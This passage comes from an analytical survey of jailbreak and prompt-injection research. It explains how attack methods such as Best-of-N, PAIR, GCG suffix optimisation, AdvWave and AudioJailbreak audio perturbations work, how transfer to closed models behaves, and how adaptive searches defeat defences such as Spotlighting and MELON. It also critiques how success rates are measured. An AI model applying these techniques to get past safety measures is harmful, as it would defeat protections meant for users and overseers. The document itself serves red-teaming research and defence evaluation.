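Guidance seemed to help more when it was used to revise the wording. Hughes and colleagues adapted PAIR to write a *prefix*, a passage placed before any request. An attacker model revised the prefix after seeing how many of four requests it worked on, and Best-of-N then altered the prefix and the request together. With speech, this raised the final success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 59% to 87%, and it matched in 31 tries what Best-of-N alone had achieved in 6,000. With text on GPT-4o, it needed 149 tries to match 6,000 tries of Best-of-N alone.

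These figures exclude the queries used to find the prefix. An attacker can reuse the prefix for many requests, so it probably still saves queries overall. But a prefix someone wrote without feedback might also have helped, and only a test with such a prefix could show what the feedback added.

### Huang and colleagues' random-mutation baseline

Huang and colleagues tested the value of feedback more directly by comparing their search over wording and sound with a random version of it on the same six voice systems. In each round, the random version picks one text mutation and one or two perturbations by chance. It applies the text mutation to the previous round's wording, regardless of how well that wording did, and never returns to an earlier candidate.

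Over 15 rounds, the guided search's success rate rose quickly and then held steady at a high level. The random version's rate fluctuated, and on Qwen2-Audio it was very high in several early rounds and then collapsed. Huang and colleagues conclude that their results come from feedback and not merely from the variety of mutations. They present the comparison as curves and a description, with no table of rates.

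The random version differs from Best-of-N, which weakens this conclusion. Best-of-N starts from the original request on every try, whereas each mutation here builds on the last, so the wording can drift further from the original in every round. After 15 rounds of shortening, expanding and rephrasing, the toy question about the sky may no longer be a good question. This drift, rather than the lack of feedback, could explain the collapse on Qwen2-Audio. The experiment is fair evidence that a search works better when it keeps good wording than when the wording drifts, but it doesn't show that feedback beats 15 fresh variations of the original prompt.

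The versions should also be compared by their best candidates, not by how steady their results are. An attacker can stop at the best round and ignore the rest, so an early peak followed by a collapse is as useful as a peak that lasts.

But the best candidate's score is inflated, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates that got lucky. Suppose a search produces 15 candidates, each with a true success rate of 0.70, and tries each one 25 times. The highest of the 15 scores will be about 0.85 on average. Huang and colleagues report rates from the best round and don't report testing the winners again, so some of the apparent gain over the earlier rounds may be luck.

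### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give guided search and blind sampling the same number of queries, the same starting prompts and mutations, and the same judge. The only difference would be whether earlier answers affect what is tried next. The best prompt from each search would then be tested again on new attempts.

A fair comparison should count every query, including any that a guided search uses for repeated scoring, training or a practice target. Huang and colleagues' search, for example, tests four samples in its first round, while the formula for the random version produces one candidate per round.

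The comparison also depends on the goal of the search. Suppose half of all altered versions of a request work 20% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who uses 25 queries on one version has about a 50% chance of at least one success. Trying 25 different versions once each, with a 10% chance of success per query, raises this to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Repeating a candidate therefore wastes queries if the attacker needs only one success, but it is the only way to recognise an input that works reliably.

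Biroli's model estimates that sampling another answer to the same altered version is at first nearly as useful as trying a new version, but the returns diminish after roughly 2 to 15 answers on the five models he tested. By that standard, 25 repeats per candidate is a lot for a search that needs only one success. A fair test should therefore report two results for each method: the share of requests for which it succeeded at least once, and the success rate of its successful versions when retested. Best-of-N could do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

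Using the same judge for both methods can still bias the comparison. A method that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to misclassify a harmless answer as a success, so a person has to check the apparent successes, as Hughes and colleagues did.

Of the recent studies discussed so far, the 2025 StyleBreak experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. It compared learned and random choices of speaking style, using the same set of styles and the same number of attempts for both, on requests not used in training. Learning helped substantially on only two of the four models. The comparison doesn't count the queries used for training, which would matter little to an attacker with thousands of requests to try but a great deal to one with only a few.

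TemplateFuzz (2026) made a similar comparison for text, and guided selection beat random selection by 22 points on Llama-2-7B. The gap is large, but it comes from one model, released in 2023, and compares the best template from each run. Confirming its size would require a retest on new requests.

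## Gradient-based attacks and what access to the weights adds

GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP all use the target's answers to guide their search. A tester with white-box access can also calculate how the answer depends on each part of the input.

Suppose the toy model has a 0.01% chance of starting its answer with "Sure, here is the colour of the sky". A black-box tester sees only a refusal. A tester with access to token probabilities can see the 0.01%, but needs another query to measure the effect of each change to the prompt. A *gradient* estimates the effects of all small changes at once. For each part of the input, it gives the direction of change that would make the chosen answer more likely and how strongly that change would matter. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

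### GCG: ranking substitutions by gradient

The best-known gradient attack on text is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the request unchanged and adds a *suffix*, usually of 20 tokens. The search tries to minimise a *loss*:

loss = −log p(opening | request and suffix)

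The opening is a first line in which the target agrees to the request, like the one about the sky. If one suffix gives the opening a probability of 0.01% and another gives it 0.1%, the losses are 9.2 and 6.9, using natural logarithms. The target would refuse almost every time with either suffix, but the second has the lower loss, so it is better. The attack relies on the fact that a model that has started to comply usually continues. The opening also repeats the request, because a suffix could otherwise get a bare "Sure" by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

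Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient. For each of the 20 positions, list the 256 tokens that should lower the loss most if they replaced the current one.
2. Pick 512 of these 5,120 substitutions at random. Each gives a new suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
3. Run the model on all 512 suffixes and measure the actual loss of each.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and go back to part 1.

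The usual setting of 500 steps therefore takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations for one suffix of 20 tokens.

Part 3 is necessary because the gradient is only an estimate, and it can be badly wrong when one token replaces another. Here are three substitutions for a suffix with a loss of 9.2, with invented numbers:

| Substitution | Loss predicted from the gradient | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| "lamp" becomes "river" | 7.0 | 9.5 |
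| "lamp" becomes "answer" | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| "of" becomes "list" | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The search keeps the third substitution, although it ranked last by gradient. It uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist from several hundred thousand possible substitutions.

Like GPTFuzzer, GCG is a mutate-and-select loop that changes a candidate, tests the results and keeps the best. Unlike GPTFuzzer, it estimates which changes will help before testing them. It can also rank the attempts that fail, whereas GPTFuzzer only scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

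Zou and colleagues tested GCG on models that are now obsolete. One suffix, built using 25 requests, worked on 98% of 100 new requests against Vicuna-7B and on 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method, reached 35% on Llama-2 with the same number of evaluations per step. It uses gradients in much the same way, but at each step it picks one position in advance and tests substitutions only there.

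These rates may be too high. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) ran GCG on other models and describes the scoring rule it took from Zou and colleagues, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". An answer that agrees to help but gives nothing useful would therefore count as a success. This is a particular risk with GCG because its search rewards only the opening line of the answer.

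### Why sound suits gradients better than text

Gradients are hard to use on text because they describe the effect of small changes, and text can only change by whole tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to adjust those numbers slightly. But the adjusted list doesn't correspond to any token, so the attacker has to replace it with a real token's list, which may be quite different. Two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, search over continuous numbers and turn the result into tokens. In Zou and colleagues' tests, neither worked on more than 1% of requests against Llama-2. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on text unreliable, although theirs had a 96% success rate against the defence RPO, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

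A digital recording consists of thousands of numbers per second, and an attacker can change each of them by a tiny amount. The standard method, *projected gradient descent*, changes all of them at every step:

δ ← clip(δ − η·g/‖g‖)

Here δ is the sound added to the recording, g is the gradient of the loss, ‖g‖ is its length and η is the step size. The clip operation cuts back any value that exceeds a chosen limit, which keeps the added sound quiet. The attacker can directly take the small step given by the gradient, so there is no need for a batch of 512 candidates.

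Gradient-based attacks on audio work only if every stage between the waveform and the answer responds smoothly to small changes, and some audio models have a stage that doesn't. SpeechGPT, for example, divides speech into short frames and replaces each frame with the nearest of a fixed set of audio tokens, which makes the input discrete, like text. A slight change to the sound usually leaves the nearest token the same, so the gradient gives no direction for adjusting the sound. Researchers call this *gradient shattering*.

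### AdvWave: choosing the tokens first

To get round this, *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) splits the problem in two. It first looks for a sequence of audio tokens that would make the target comply, ignoring how they would sound. It then adjusts the waveform until each frame falls close to its chosen token and away from the others. The second stage can use gradients because every step before the frames are replaced by tokens is smooth.

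AdvWave also adapts the opening it tries to get from the model. SpeechGPT often repeats a question before answering it, so "Sure!" would be an unlikely start even to a harmless answer. AdvWave first asks a harmless version of the question and uses the form of the answer as its target. This gave higher success rates than a fixed "Sure!" on all three models tested. AdvWave adds its sound at the end of the request to avoid damaging the spoken words, and shapes the sound to resemble an everyday noise such as a car horn.

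Kang and colleagues compared it with text attacks that a speech synthesiser read aloud, on 520 requests. A language model trained to recognise harmful answers was the judge:

| Target | Plain spoken request | GCG read aloud | AutoDAN read aloud | AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5% | 17% | 0.1% | 60% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2% | 7% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama-Omni | 52% | 55% | 24% | 75% |

AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, scoring them by the loss without using its gradient. Kang and colleagues prepared both text attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, on the language models underlying the audio models, whereas AdvWave attacked the audio models directly. The table is therefore clearer evidence for the value of attacking the actual target than for the value of gradients. On Qwen2-Audio, AutoDAN's readable prompts came much closer to AdvWave's results than GCG's suffixes did.

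AdvWave achieved near-perfect success against the voice version of GPT-4o without using gradients. Kang and colleagues had no access to that model's weights, so they used a loop like PAIR's and had a synthesiser speak each rewritten request. The loop needed fewer than 30 queries per request.

### AudioJailbreak: one sound for many requests and rooms

In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open models that don't convert sound into tokens, so gradients could reach the waveform directly. Optimising a recording took 154 seconds on average. When they built a separate recording for each request and set no effective limit on how loud the added sound could be, on every model at least 46% of the recordings worked at least once in ten tries.

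An attacker may also want a single sound that works with many requests, or one that still works when played in a room. In both cases, the program averages the loss over many situations before taking each step, using several requests for the first aim and simulated echoes of several rooms for the second. In a real room, with the loudspeaker two metres from the microphone, 88% of recordings worked on Qwen-Audio at least once in ten tries. The success rate of an earlier gradient attack that ignored echoes fell to zero, while VoiceJailbreak, which uses handwritten stories, did about as well as it had with uploaded files. Echoes can disrupt a precisely shaped waveform while leaving spoken words intelligible.

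AudioJailbreak can also start from a recording that contains no request at all, such as music or birdsong. It then uses the gradient to adjust the sound until the target begins to answer a question that can't be heard in the recording. In a listening test, 30 people judged that 90% of the recordings based on music or sound effects contained no instruction. Of the recordings based on the spoken request itself, they recognised 83% as harmful.

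### Attacking text and sound together

*On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) describes attacks that optimise text and audio together against four models that accept both in the same prompt. The text contains the request followed by a suffix, and the audio is an unrelated recording with added noise. At each step, the program moves the noise along the gradient, then tests a batch of token substitutions in the suffix with the altered recording in the prompt. The researchers built each attack on eight requests and tested it on 480 others.

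The combined attack succeeded between 1.5 and 20 times as often as text or audio alone. The largest factors probably come from cases where one of the single attacks almost never succeeded. Against Gemma 3N, for instance, suffixes alone had a success rate of 3%, but the attack worked more often when the program also optimised several seconds of music. The text-only attack tested just 32 candidates per step for 1,000 steps, an eighth of GCG's usual total, so a full-sized text attack might have narrowed the gap.

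Attacks through audio alone were consistently weaker than attacks through text alone, even though Krishnan and colleagues had chosen models whose audio stages let gradients through, and had rewritten some of the code to make this possible. Smooth gradients make a sound easy to optimise, but the sound may still have little influence on the answer. They suggest that the speech encoder dampens the noise. The comparison also put audio at a disadvantage, because they kept the noise too faint to notice but let the suffix contain any words.

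Early in the search, most of the improvement came from the suffix, and the noise mattered more later. Krishnan and colleagues therefore tried optimising the suffix first, without any audio, and the noise afterwards. This cut the computing time to between a sixth and a quarter and lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points on average, but by little or nothing when both the suffix and the recording were long.

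### Transfer from open models to closed ones

An outside attacker can't compute gradients on a hosted model, but can build an attack on an open one and hope that it works elsewhere. Zou and colleagues made this idea famous in 2023. They built suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, and tried them on 388 requests. The second column gives the results for a single suffix built on both models, and the third counts a success if any of four suffixes worked:

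| Target | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 29% | 47% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 38% | 48% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36% | 66% |

(The running text of the paper gives 53.6% for GPT-4 instead of 47%. PaLM-2 also had eight chances to answer each prompt, which raises its figures.)

Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier to attack because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, transfer depends on a resemblance between models that an attacker can't count on. Transfer also got worse if the search ran for too long. In the second half of a run, the loss on the open models kept falling slowly while the success rate on the closed models dropped, so the suffix was adapting to peculiarities of the open models.

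All these models are obsolete, and later attacks on speech models have been much less successful. Kang and colleagues found that audio optimised on SpeechGPT rarely worked on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues tried recordings from each of their eight open models on the audio version of GPT-4o, and none produced a harmful answer. They had some success with a different attack, in which a sound played after an ordinary user's question makes the model reply with a fixed, rude refusal. Depending on the open model, this worked at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of prompts. This attack is a nuisance to the user but not a jailbreak, and developers have little reason to cover it in safety training.

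Transfer between the open audio models varied widely. Recordings made on other models worked in at least one of ten tries for no more than 4% of requests to Qwen2-Audio, but for 33% to 100% of requests to SALMONN. The SALMONN figures are weak evidence because they apparently rest on only three requests. Chen and colleagues left out any request that had worked without an attack, and every SALMONN figure is a multiple of a third.

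### How the two approaches compare

The 256,000 evaluations in a GCG run are not directly comparable to the 90 queries in a PAIR run, because GCG's evaluations take place on the attacker's own computer and each one only measures the probability of a given opening, which takes less computation than generating an answer. The operator of a hosted target sees nothing until the finished suffix arrives, so a limit on queries gives no protection. Black-box search needs far less computing power, but the operator can notice and block an account that sends hundreds of similar prompts. Developers can use both methods because they have the weights of their own models.

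GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, so they are easier to detect than the readable prompts of PAIR or GPTFuzzer. A filter can calculate a prompt's *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability a language model gives each token based on the ones before it. Random strings have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences. Chen and colleagues note that such a check may easily catch gibberish. They also found that GCG's suffixes were ineffective when read aloud to a cascaded system, while handwritten jailbreaks still worked. A speech synthesiser can't pronounce stray punctuation, and a speech recogniser won't reproduce words that don't exist.

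A perplexity check does not protect against an optimised recording. When Chen and colleagues transcribed their music and birdsong recordings and ran the transcripts through a moderation filter, the toxicity scores were near zero. Altering the audio before the model receives it helps more. Compression and added noise lowered the attack's success rate on harmful requests, though it stayed above 20% with ten tries per recording.

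Few studies show whether gradient-based or black-box attacks work better on the same target. For text, Nasr and colleagues' results for the two approaches against RPO differ by only two points. For audio, *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark with 12 models and eight attacks, uses the black-box version of AdvWave because it performed better than the white-box one. The black-box version rewrites the words while the white-box version adds a sound, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. Chen and colleagues' attack beat VoiceJailbreak on nearly every model they tested, but VoiceJailbreak doesn't search.

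None of the three audio papers by Kang, Chen and Krishnan and their colleagues compares waveform-gradient attacks with a black-box search over sound on the same open models. Feng and colleagues consider the set-ups of earlier studies too different for a direct comparison, and their own test of ten models includes no gradient attack. On Qwen2-Audio, AdvWave succeeded on 88.4% of 520 requests. Huang and colleagues' black-box search over wording and sound reached 88.3% on the same model, but that figure is the average share of successful attempts on 21 requests, taken from the best round of each search. The similar figures are therefore very weak evidence that the two methods are equally effective.

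## Human red-teamers compared with automated search

In a 2025 contest, human red-teamers broke every system the organisers set them, including several that a strong automated search had failed to break. But hundreds of people took part, and the search ran only once on each system. Most comparisons between people and programs involve similarly unequal effort.

### What people do better

People can invent a new kind of attack, whereas an automated search explores the variations allowed by the mutations and instructions that someone gives it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) names three strategies that people discovered and automated methods did not find unaided: spreading a request over several turns, putting it in the past tense, and splitting it into pieces. These strategies then worked on many models. Nasr and colleagues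 noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their own search had found.

Programs can copy a new kind of attack once it is known. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), experts who could hold a conversation with the target had success rates between 19% and 65% higher than six automated attacks combined, across four defences. The automated attacks were all single-turn. *AutoAdv* (2025) then automated such conversations, and its success rate rose with the number of turns on all four of its targets. The experts' lead in 2024 may have come as much from the extra turns as from their skill.

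People can also work out how a defence operates. Suppose a filter in front of the toy model blocks every question that contains the word "sky". Someone who sees that "How high is the sky?" also gets a refusal will guess the rule and ask about sapphires instead. A search might also ask about sapphires, but only by chance. Nasr and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much it helps to know how a defence works. Against MELON, a defence that runs the target twice and compares its actions, their search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the second run and 95% of the time with full information about the defence.

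A person can change the goal midway, while an automated search keeps optimising its score even when the score no longer measures anything useful. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker model had to make the target print a certain phrase. It found that repeating a string many times raised the score, but the higher score revealed nothing about the defence. A person who notices this can correct the scoring, or drop the original aim and follow up a more serious failure.

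### What programs do better

Programs can run more tests than people can and repeat them more often. For *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024), Shen, Wu and colleagues held about 1,000 conversations by hand over ten days to test 30 questions on GPT-4o's voice mode. Repeating every attempt 25 times, as Huang and colleagues' program does, would have been impractical. A program can also rerun the same tests whenever the developer updates the model.

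Automation also spares testers from reading distressing material all day, an argument that *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) discusses alongside cost. And programs find inputs that people are unlikely to think of, such as GCG's gibberish suffixes.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A *static* test sends a defence a fixed list of known attacks. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. The toy filter that blocks "sky" would get a perfect score on a static list of questions about the sky but fail an adaptive test within minutes.

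*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) retests twelve published defences in this way. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten target *prompt injections*. These are instructions hidden in material that an AI assistant reads for its user, such as an email, to make the assistant act against the user's wishes. The defences fall into four groups: added instructions, extra training, separate filters, and checks that rely on a secret.

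Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

- *Gradient.* They ran GCG, but only against RPO.
- *Reinforcement learning.* An attacker model made five attempts per session, over 32 sessions for each case, and training adjusted its weights.
- *Genetic search.* A language model read a selection of earlier attempts, with the target's responses and scores from 1 to 10, and wrote new versions. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario.
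- *People.* More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

They chose whichever attacks they expected to work best on each defence, so the results don't rank the four families.

The attacks that used reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on extra training, and against Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret key. They succeeded nearly every time against RPO. Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model with extra training against prompt injection, while the genetic search reached 96%.

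For the other seven defences, Nasr and colleagues give success rates on 80 prompt-injection scenarios with several underlying models. Two of the models show how much the choice matters:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
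| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are prompting defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks against these defences succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the researchers' own search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

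This is a fair summary for only some models. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model that static attacks rarely broke even without Spotlighting (5%). On GPT-5 Mini, the static attacks never worked, even with no defence, so a static test on that model would have made any defence look perfect. The search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% with no defence to 47% with Spotlighting. That drop is hard to attribute to chance, and it doesn't fit the paper's claim that prompting defences add no robustness.

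### Does an unlimited budget overstate the risk?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is robust only if it withstands attackers who know its design, adapt to it and have plenty of computing power. The reasoning comes from computer security. A developer must choose a defence before release, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. A defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack gets through, however many known attacks it blocks.

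One objection is that few real attackers have unlimited resources. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defences can be broken, not how hard it is, and that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing gives no real security. The objection is also weaker where the genetic search succeeded, because the median number of queries there ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. One person with an ordinary account could send that many in a day.

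But those medians cover only successful attacks. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the median successful attack took about 74 queries, but in more than half of the scenarios the attack still failed after the full 800. Some defences therefore do considerably increase the number of queries an attack needs on some models.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the information available to the automated attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and StruQ used the probabilities that the target model assigned to the desired words, and the attacker model also received the method section of each defence's paper. The genetic search against the filters had access to their confidence scores. An outsider attacking a commercial product would usually have none of this information, except perhaps the paper.

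Only one attacker has to run a successful search if others can copy the result. Adaptive testing is the right way to find out whether a determined attacker can succeed, but it doesn't measure how often casual misuse succeeds. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

### People and search on the same scenarios

The contest had 40 challenges, all prompt injections. Participants typed an attack into a web page, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Participants collectively solved all 40 challenges.

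The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of the defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it, but Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so participants kept resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked. They could also reuse what they had learned from one challenge on another.

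Nasr and colleagues also report results from the genetic search for 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries. This comparison favors the people because it sets a whole crowd against one run of a program. If each of 300 people has only a 1% chance of solving a scenario, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results vary a lot between runs, so repeated runs would probably raise its success rate too.

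The result is much closer when the search is compared with individuals. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. So a single run of the search was about as good as a keen contestant, though the contestants didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

### Comparisons on the Crucible platform

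Dreadnode, a security company, runs a platform called Crucible on which people try to make protected AI systems reveal a hidden code. The code is either right or wrong, so scoring an attempt doesn't require a judge. Most of the challenges are prompt injections or other security problems rather than jailbreaks in the strict sense.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of the challenges. Users who worked only by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, compared with 69.5% in the 347 cases where a user ran a program at least part of the time. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8.

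The difference is hard to interpret because users chose whether to automate, and people who can write an attack program may be better attackers anyway. The researchers also relied partly on volume to separate the groups, labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who gives up after a few attempts therefore counts as a manual failure, so the comparison partly measures persistence.

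Manual successes took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The paper reports this as 5.2 times faster, but its medians give 7.7. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't usually write a program for a challenge they can solve in five minutes, so easy challenges lower the manual times.

In a second study, *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 70 Crucible challenges with the same description and starter code that people receive. Each model attempted each challenge ten times, except GPT-4.5, which made about five attempts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 at least once and succeeded in 47% of its runs. On one hard challenge, 4 of 69 people succeeded, and three models each succeeded in one of ten runs. On another, 5 of 90 people succeeded and no model did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would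 probably solve more.

Dawson and colleagues claim that the agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges, but this seems to be mostly an effect of how they measured time. On the challenge that 4 of 69 people solved, the average human time was 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days, which must include time away from the task. Mulla and colleagues, using data from the same platform, count all the time between a user's first submission and the successful one, including breaks. If Dawson and colleagues did the same, their figure largely reflects how long people took to return to the challenge.

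Neither study compares costs in money. Dawson and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 15,000 tokens in a successful run and 87,000 in a failed one. Since it failed slightly more often than it succeeded, it used about 113,000 tokens per success, counting failed runs. There is no equivalent figure for the human red-teamers. The contest's prizes totaled $500 per challenge, and most participants received no money.

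### Will people fall behind?

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They ran four automated attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 pairs of attacker models and targets. Stronger attacker models did better, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They measured capability by the score p on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and fitted a formula to the results:

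logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(p of attacker) − logit(p of target)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). To forecast human performance, they assumed that a person scores 0.898. The formula then gives a success rate of about 31% against a target with the same score and about 11% against one that scores 0.95.

No people took part in this study. The forecast assumes that a person attacks like a language model with the same exam score, but Panfilov and colleagues concede that people learn throughout their lives and reuse tricks from one request to another. Four early Llama models were far harder to break than their scores predicted, so exam scores don't capture everything that makes a target resistant. The predicted decline has not yet appeared in the contest, where people broke every challenge on models as strong as GPT-5, though success on some of the GPT-5 challenges was so rare that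 the printed rate rounds to 0.0%.

### Attacking GPT-4o's voice by hand

None of these comparisons includes speech. The usual hand-made baseline is VoiceJailbreak, a 2024 attack by Shen, Wu and colleagues that uses spoken stories. They took five questions from each of six forbidden scenarios, such as fraud and hate speech. They converted the questions to audio with a speech synthesiser and played the recordings from a laptop to a phone about 10 cm away running the ChatGPT app. Two of them labelled the answers.

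| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.233 |
| Text jailbreaks read aloud | 0.033 |
| VoiceJailbreak | 0.778 |

The text jailbreaks did worse than asking directly. They took almost three minutes to read out, compared with eight seconds for VoiceJailbreak's prompts, and GPT-4o sometimes started answering during a pause, before the question was read. It also refused most of them even when the question was harmless, so it may have been detecting the jailbreaks themselves. The paper presents the result as a rise from 0.033 to 0.778, but the rise from 0.233, the figure for plain questions, is a better measure of what the story adds.

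These rates were measured on the 2024 version of GPT-4o and can't be compared directly with later automated results. With five questions per scenario, a change in one answer shifts a prompt's rate for that scenario by 0.2. The average of 0.778 comes from three prompts on 30 questions, or 90 conversations. Huang and colleagues' 0.816 on GPT-4o comes from different requests and from the best round of each search. VoiceJailbreak's prompts also had two turns, and the rate for one of them fell from 0.733 to 0.600 when the researchers put everything into a single turn.

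The systems may also have differed. Shen and colleagues could reach the voice mode only through the app, with whatever filters it had at the time. They describe it as an end-to-end model, following OpenAI's announcement, but could not inspect it. VoiceJailbreak changes only the wording, so it could have worked on a cascaded system too.

### Combining people and programs

Many automated attacks depend on human input. GPTFuzzer starts from human-written templates, and the attacker models in PAIR and similar methods receive examples that people selected.

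A more deliberate hybrid assigns testers and programs the tasks each does best. Suppose a tester discovers that the toy model will name the forbidden colour when it solves a crossword, and writes three crossword clues as seeds. A program produces hundreds of variations, tries each one several times, and runs the successful ones again after every update. The tester checks the apparent successes and decides what to look for next. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes such a system, in which an AI agent runs the tests while a human operator concentrates on strategy. *Effective Automation* warns that relying too heavily on automation can reduce the independence that makes human testers useful.

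Mulla and colleagues also recommend combining manual and automated attacks, but their data don't clearly support this. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used only programs. This doesn't show that combining them is worse, because many users may have turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would leave the combined group with the harder cases.

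To find out what human seeds add, researchers would need to run the same search twice with the same query budget, once from seeds written by people and once from seeds written by a model. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people solved all 29 shared scenarios, while the automated search failed on 9. The researchers could use successful human attacks from the other 20 as seeds for a new attempt on those 9.

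## Success rate: what the number measures

In 2024, Best-of-N succeeded on 78% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 10,000 tries. When Hughes and colleagues sent the same requests once, unaltered, 0.6% succeeded. When they resent altered prompts that had already worked, 46% of the repeats succeeded. A paper could report any of these three figures as a "success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that papers often define the term ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

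### Three quantities with one name

*Success per attempt* is the share of all attempts that succeed. *Success per request within N attempts* is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. *Success on retest* is how often the best candidate for each request works when the tester runs it again, averaged over the requests.

Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of four questions for the toy model, which must not say "blue", and tries each version once. The tester then picks one successful version of each question and runs it 20 more times:

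| Question about | Successes in 10 attempts | Any success? | Successes in 20 retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky | 4 | Yes | 12 |
| The French flag | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| A sapphire | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Denim | 0 | No | Nothing to retest, counted as 0 |
| Success rate | 15% | 75% | 20% |

Even the retest figure depends on a choice, because it rises to 27% if the tester leaves out the denim question.

Success per attempt estimates how often a casual user would succeed. Success within N attempts describes an attacker who can keep trying, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites work for the view that it measures practical risk more faithfully. This rate means little without N, since it rises with every extra attempt. Retesting a prompt matters most to someone who wants to keep or share it.

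Real results from the voice attack by Huang and colleagues show the same difference. Each of their 21 requests succeeded at least once on all six systems, so the success rate per request was 100%. The paper's headline rate for GPT-4o is 81.6% because it averages the 25 runs of each request's best round.

Researchers sometimes compare two of these quantities as if they were the same. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) reports a success rate of 89% for its own method on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 31% for GCG. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, GCG got one answer per request. The paper's method sampled 392 answers, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted the attack as a success if the judge rated that answer harmful. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful one about 98% of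 the time.

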